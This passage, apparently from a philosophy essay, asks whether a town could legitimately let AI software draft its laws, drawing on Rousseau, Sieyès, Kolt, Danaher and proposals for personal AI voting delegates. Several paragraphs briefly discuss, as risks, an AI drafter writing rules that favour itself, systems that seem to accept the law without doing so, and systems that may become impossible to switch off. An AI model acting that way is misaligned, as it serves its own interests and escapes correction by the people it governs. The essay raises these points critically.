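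This reading would suit an AI legislature very well. If watering hours merely spell out the constitution, the software that sets them belongs to the government, and the people can appoint it, watch it and dismiss it. The difficulty is that a ban covering every garden seems to meet Rousseau's own definition of a law. Rousseau does let others carry out what the people has decided, since "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will." But it is hard to count choosing between a ban and a charge on heavy users as carrying out a decision when nobody has made one yet.

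Writing before Britain's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, Loughlin denied that it would be a moment of sovereign decision, because the government had called it at a time of its own choosing to manage a split in its party. The town should therefore not let the software choose when to hold a constitutional vote or what the question will be.

Huq doubts that there is a single popular will to wake. He prefers the view of the Abbé Sieyès, the French revolutionary pamphleteer, who argued in 1789 that a common will forms through "proposing, listening, consulting, changing one's opinions," not by counting views that people reach alone at home. Sieyès concluded that representatives must do this deliberating. His argument counts against Rousseau's solitary voter and against Ben, who also reaches his view alone at home. But it does not rule out the last arrangement if an elected convention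 reaches a constitution through debate, as the one in Massachusetts did.

### How much the people can leave to others

The share of pages that residents write is a poor measure of self-legislation. Suppose they write a 20-page constitution and the software then makes 1,000 laws a year of 20 pages each. After ten years, the residents have written about one page in 10,000. But one sentence in their constitution requiring that every household have water for drinking and washing may matter more to them than all the rules on hoses.

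A better question is how different the laws would have been if another drafter had worked under the same constitution. The town could test this before adopting the constitution by having two AI systems draft laws under it. If one system bans daytime watering and the other charges heavy users, the constitution left that question open, and the residents may not mind. If one system lets inspectors enter homes without a warrant and the other forbids it, the residents have not settled something they care about, whatever the preamble says about the people. Ricaud and Galushko found that different models wrote very different constitutions from the same instructions, so the test would probably reveal some unexpected differences.

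German law limits how parliament can delegate lawmaking to ministers. The Basic Law of 1949 requires any statute that lets ministers make regulations to state the content, purpose and extent of that power, and the Constitutional Court requires parliament to decide essential matters itself, above all those that affect basic rights. The town could likewise let the software set watering hours but leave decisions about prison sentences to the residents. Somebody must then decide which matters are essential. A court could do it, or the residents could have the right to take back any subject by collecting enough signatures. If they had that right and left a subject alone, we could infer much more from their silence than from Carla's.

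Even a careful division of authority can erode. Rousseau observed that when several bodies share the work of government, the smaller ones sooner or later acquire the most authority, if only because they can get business done faster. Software that drafts a law in seconds has much more of that advantage. Suppose the constitution promises "adequate" water, and over ten years the software writes two hundred rules that treat a certain pressure as adequate. Judges and residents get used to that standard, and by the next constitutional vote the software's rules have settled what the word means.

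This would happen faster if AI systems also interpreted the constitution, as Kolt expects them to. The number of laws left to others therefore matters less than who has the final say on what the constitution means. If whoever drafts the laws also has that say, the people are authors in name only, even under a long and detailed constitution.

### A lawmaker that the law does not bind

No AI system will ever pay the fifty-euro fine, and Rousseau gives a reason to think this matters. In Book III he says that equal citizens can all prescribe what all must do, but that nobody may demand of another "what he does not do himself." Earlier he had called the undertakings that hold a society together "obligatory only because they are mutual." He also argued that a ruler could not be above the law, because the ruler was a member of the state.

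Rousseau immediately adds that the right to demand of others what one does not do oneself is exactly the right that the people give to the government when they set it up. A traffic officer, for example, may stop the cars and walk across the road herself. So the demand for reciprocity does not keep an unbound AI system out of public office. It could give orders under a law, but on Rousseau's account it could not make the law.

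That does not affect the approval rule, under which the software drafts a rule, as Rousseau's Legislator did, and the residents enact it and are all bound by it. Under the objection rule, a rule is put into effect by something it does not bind. The same is true under the people's constitution if ordinary laws are really laws. Reiter's exclusion rule drew the same distinction between Ben and Carla.

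Human lawmakers, like an AI drafter, have often not been bound by the laws they wrote. Until 1995 the United States Congress exempted itself from many of the workplace laws it imposed on other employers, and for most of history men made laws that bound only women. These lawmakers could be made subject to the same laws, as Congress eventually was. That remedy isn't available for an AI that doesn't do the things the laws regulate.

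AI systems might nevertheless have a stake in some laws, which could be worse than having none. Kolt argues that AI agents which trade, sign contracts and act in the world will in practice be subject to law, whatever their legal status. They could then write rules that apply to them. His example is an agent that relaxes cryptocurrency regulation in order to do business online. In the town, the software might run in a data centre cooled by the reservoir, and a draft that banned daytime watering but exempted industrial cooling would deserve a close look.

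Punishing such a drafter may not work. Kolt doubts that the threat of fines or deletion would deter AI agents the way punishment deters people, and he thinks it may become impossible to switch off systems more capable than ourselves. He instead considers whether designers could give AI agents what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. People who have it judge their own conduct by the rules and don't follow them only to avoid penalties. Kolt thinks giving AI agents this point of view would be difficult, since a system might behave as though it accepted the law without accepting it.

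Even if the designers succeeded, the software would lose nothing by respecting the watering ban, so it would lack the motive that Rousseau thought made voters fair. The town could try to give the software's operators that motive by requiring them to live there, but they would then have gardens and interests of their own, and would no longer be the outsiders Rousseau wanted as drafters.

### Reasons that the losers can check

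Other writers worry more about whether people can understand how a law was made than about who bears it. The Irish philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argued that governments threaten the legitimacy of their decisions when they rely on algorithmic processes that citizens can neither understand nor take part in. He expected that neither resisting such systems nor adapting to them would succeed without sacrificing other things we value.

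This danger is smaller for laws than for decisions about individuals. If an algorithm refuses me a benefit, I may never learn why, but if an AI system writes a watering ban, I can read the ban and judge it without knowing anything about the system. I can't tell from the text, though, why the town is voting on a ban and not on a charge for heavy users.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022), Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari use a theory on which a decision by officials or judges is democratically legitimate only if it serves the democratic lawmaker's ends and rests on reasons that fit those ends and that the public can examine. They argue that machine-learning decisions do not meet this standard by themselves, because statistical operations are not reasons of that kind. They do not rule out every use, but they ask that institutions around the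 software supply the reasons.

Their theory assumes that officials serve the ends of a democratic lawmaker. A town whose residents can only veto laws has no such lawmaker, so nobody can say whose ends the software's drafts should serve. The theory fits better when the residents propose laws or write the constitution, because they then set the ends the software should serve and can ask whether a draft serves those ends.

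Lazar and Manuali consider the people who lose a decision. After a majority vote, the losers can see how they lost, which gives them some reason to accept the result. If a language model picks the outcome, they cannot repeat or inspect the selection, and running the model again with different random settings might produce something quite different. The AI legislature involves both kinds of choice. The 499 can count the votes against them, but the charge might have been on the ballot if the model had been run again.

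A veto also needs a fixed text. Kolt fears that AI systems could change rules faster than people can learn them, or write rules that adjust themselves from moment to moment. He thinks self-adjusting rules would lack the publicity and generality of law. The town's software might sensibly shorten the watering hours whenever the reservoir drops. Residents could then refuse the formula, if they understood it, but not the hours it set on a particular day.

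### A delegate for every citizen

If an AI system writes more laws than people can read, each person could use another to review them. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that examines each proposed law and votes on it based on her political views. The citizen decides how much freedom the agent has and can step in on any matter. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer and hopes it would bring back direct democracy, which large societies gave up because citizens lacked the time.

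AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, imagines AI agents that could do more than vote yes or no on a ballot. Today a popular idea can fail because of a small flaw in its wording, and its supporters may wait years for another chance. Agents could answer questions with many options as often as the government asked, and could consult the people they represent when unsure. The excerpt also warns that people may lose the habit of democracy, because they form their opinions partly by arguing about them.

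In Carla's town, such delegates would help a good deal. Hers would read all thousand laws, tell her about the ten that affect her, and look for 500 others who want to refuse the same law she does. If it didn't object to a law, that would mean more than an unread notice in a drawer, because something would have read the law on her behalf.

A delegate that predicted her vote correctly 95 times in 100 would still cast 50 wrong votes a year, and she would not know which. If mistakes were independent, they might largely cancel out across the town, but delegates built on the same model would tend to make the same ones. Kolt expects a handful of models to underlie most AI systems that deal with law. Condorcet's theorem would then not apply, because it assumes independent voters. If all the delegates repeat one model's answer, the town is right only as often as that model is. And if the same company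 made the drafter and the delegates, the delegates might be especially likely to miss faults in the drafts.

Lazar and Manuali object even to delegates that predict well. A delegate trained on what Carla said last year treats her opinions as fixed, though talking to a neighbour who disagreed might have changed her mind. Rousseau claims that another will is either the same as mine or different, but on most of the thousand laws Carla has no opinion yet, so the delegate has no will of hers to match. It can only supply the will she would probably have had, which is closer to hypothetical consent than to a vote. When she has told the delegate what she wants and why, it acts much more like the solicitor.

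Lavi sees a further obstacle, which she calls almost paradoxical. Someone powerful would have to set up the system, and it would take power away from them. Her only answer is that nobody will ever use the idea unless someone develops it.

Her delegates vote on each proposal, but the paper doesn't specify who makes the proposals. If the AI legislature makes them all, everyone in the town is like Ben, but tireless and well informed. It would be a small technical step to let the delegates also turn their owners' complaints into drafts, compare them with other people's and put those with enough support to a vote. Ben could then tell his delegate that heavy users should pay more, and the town might vote on it by June.
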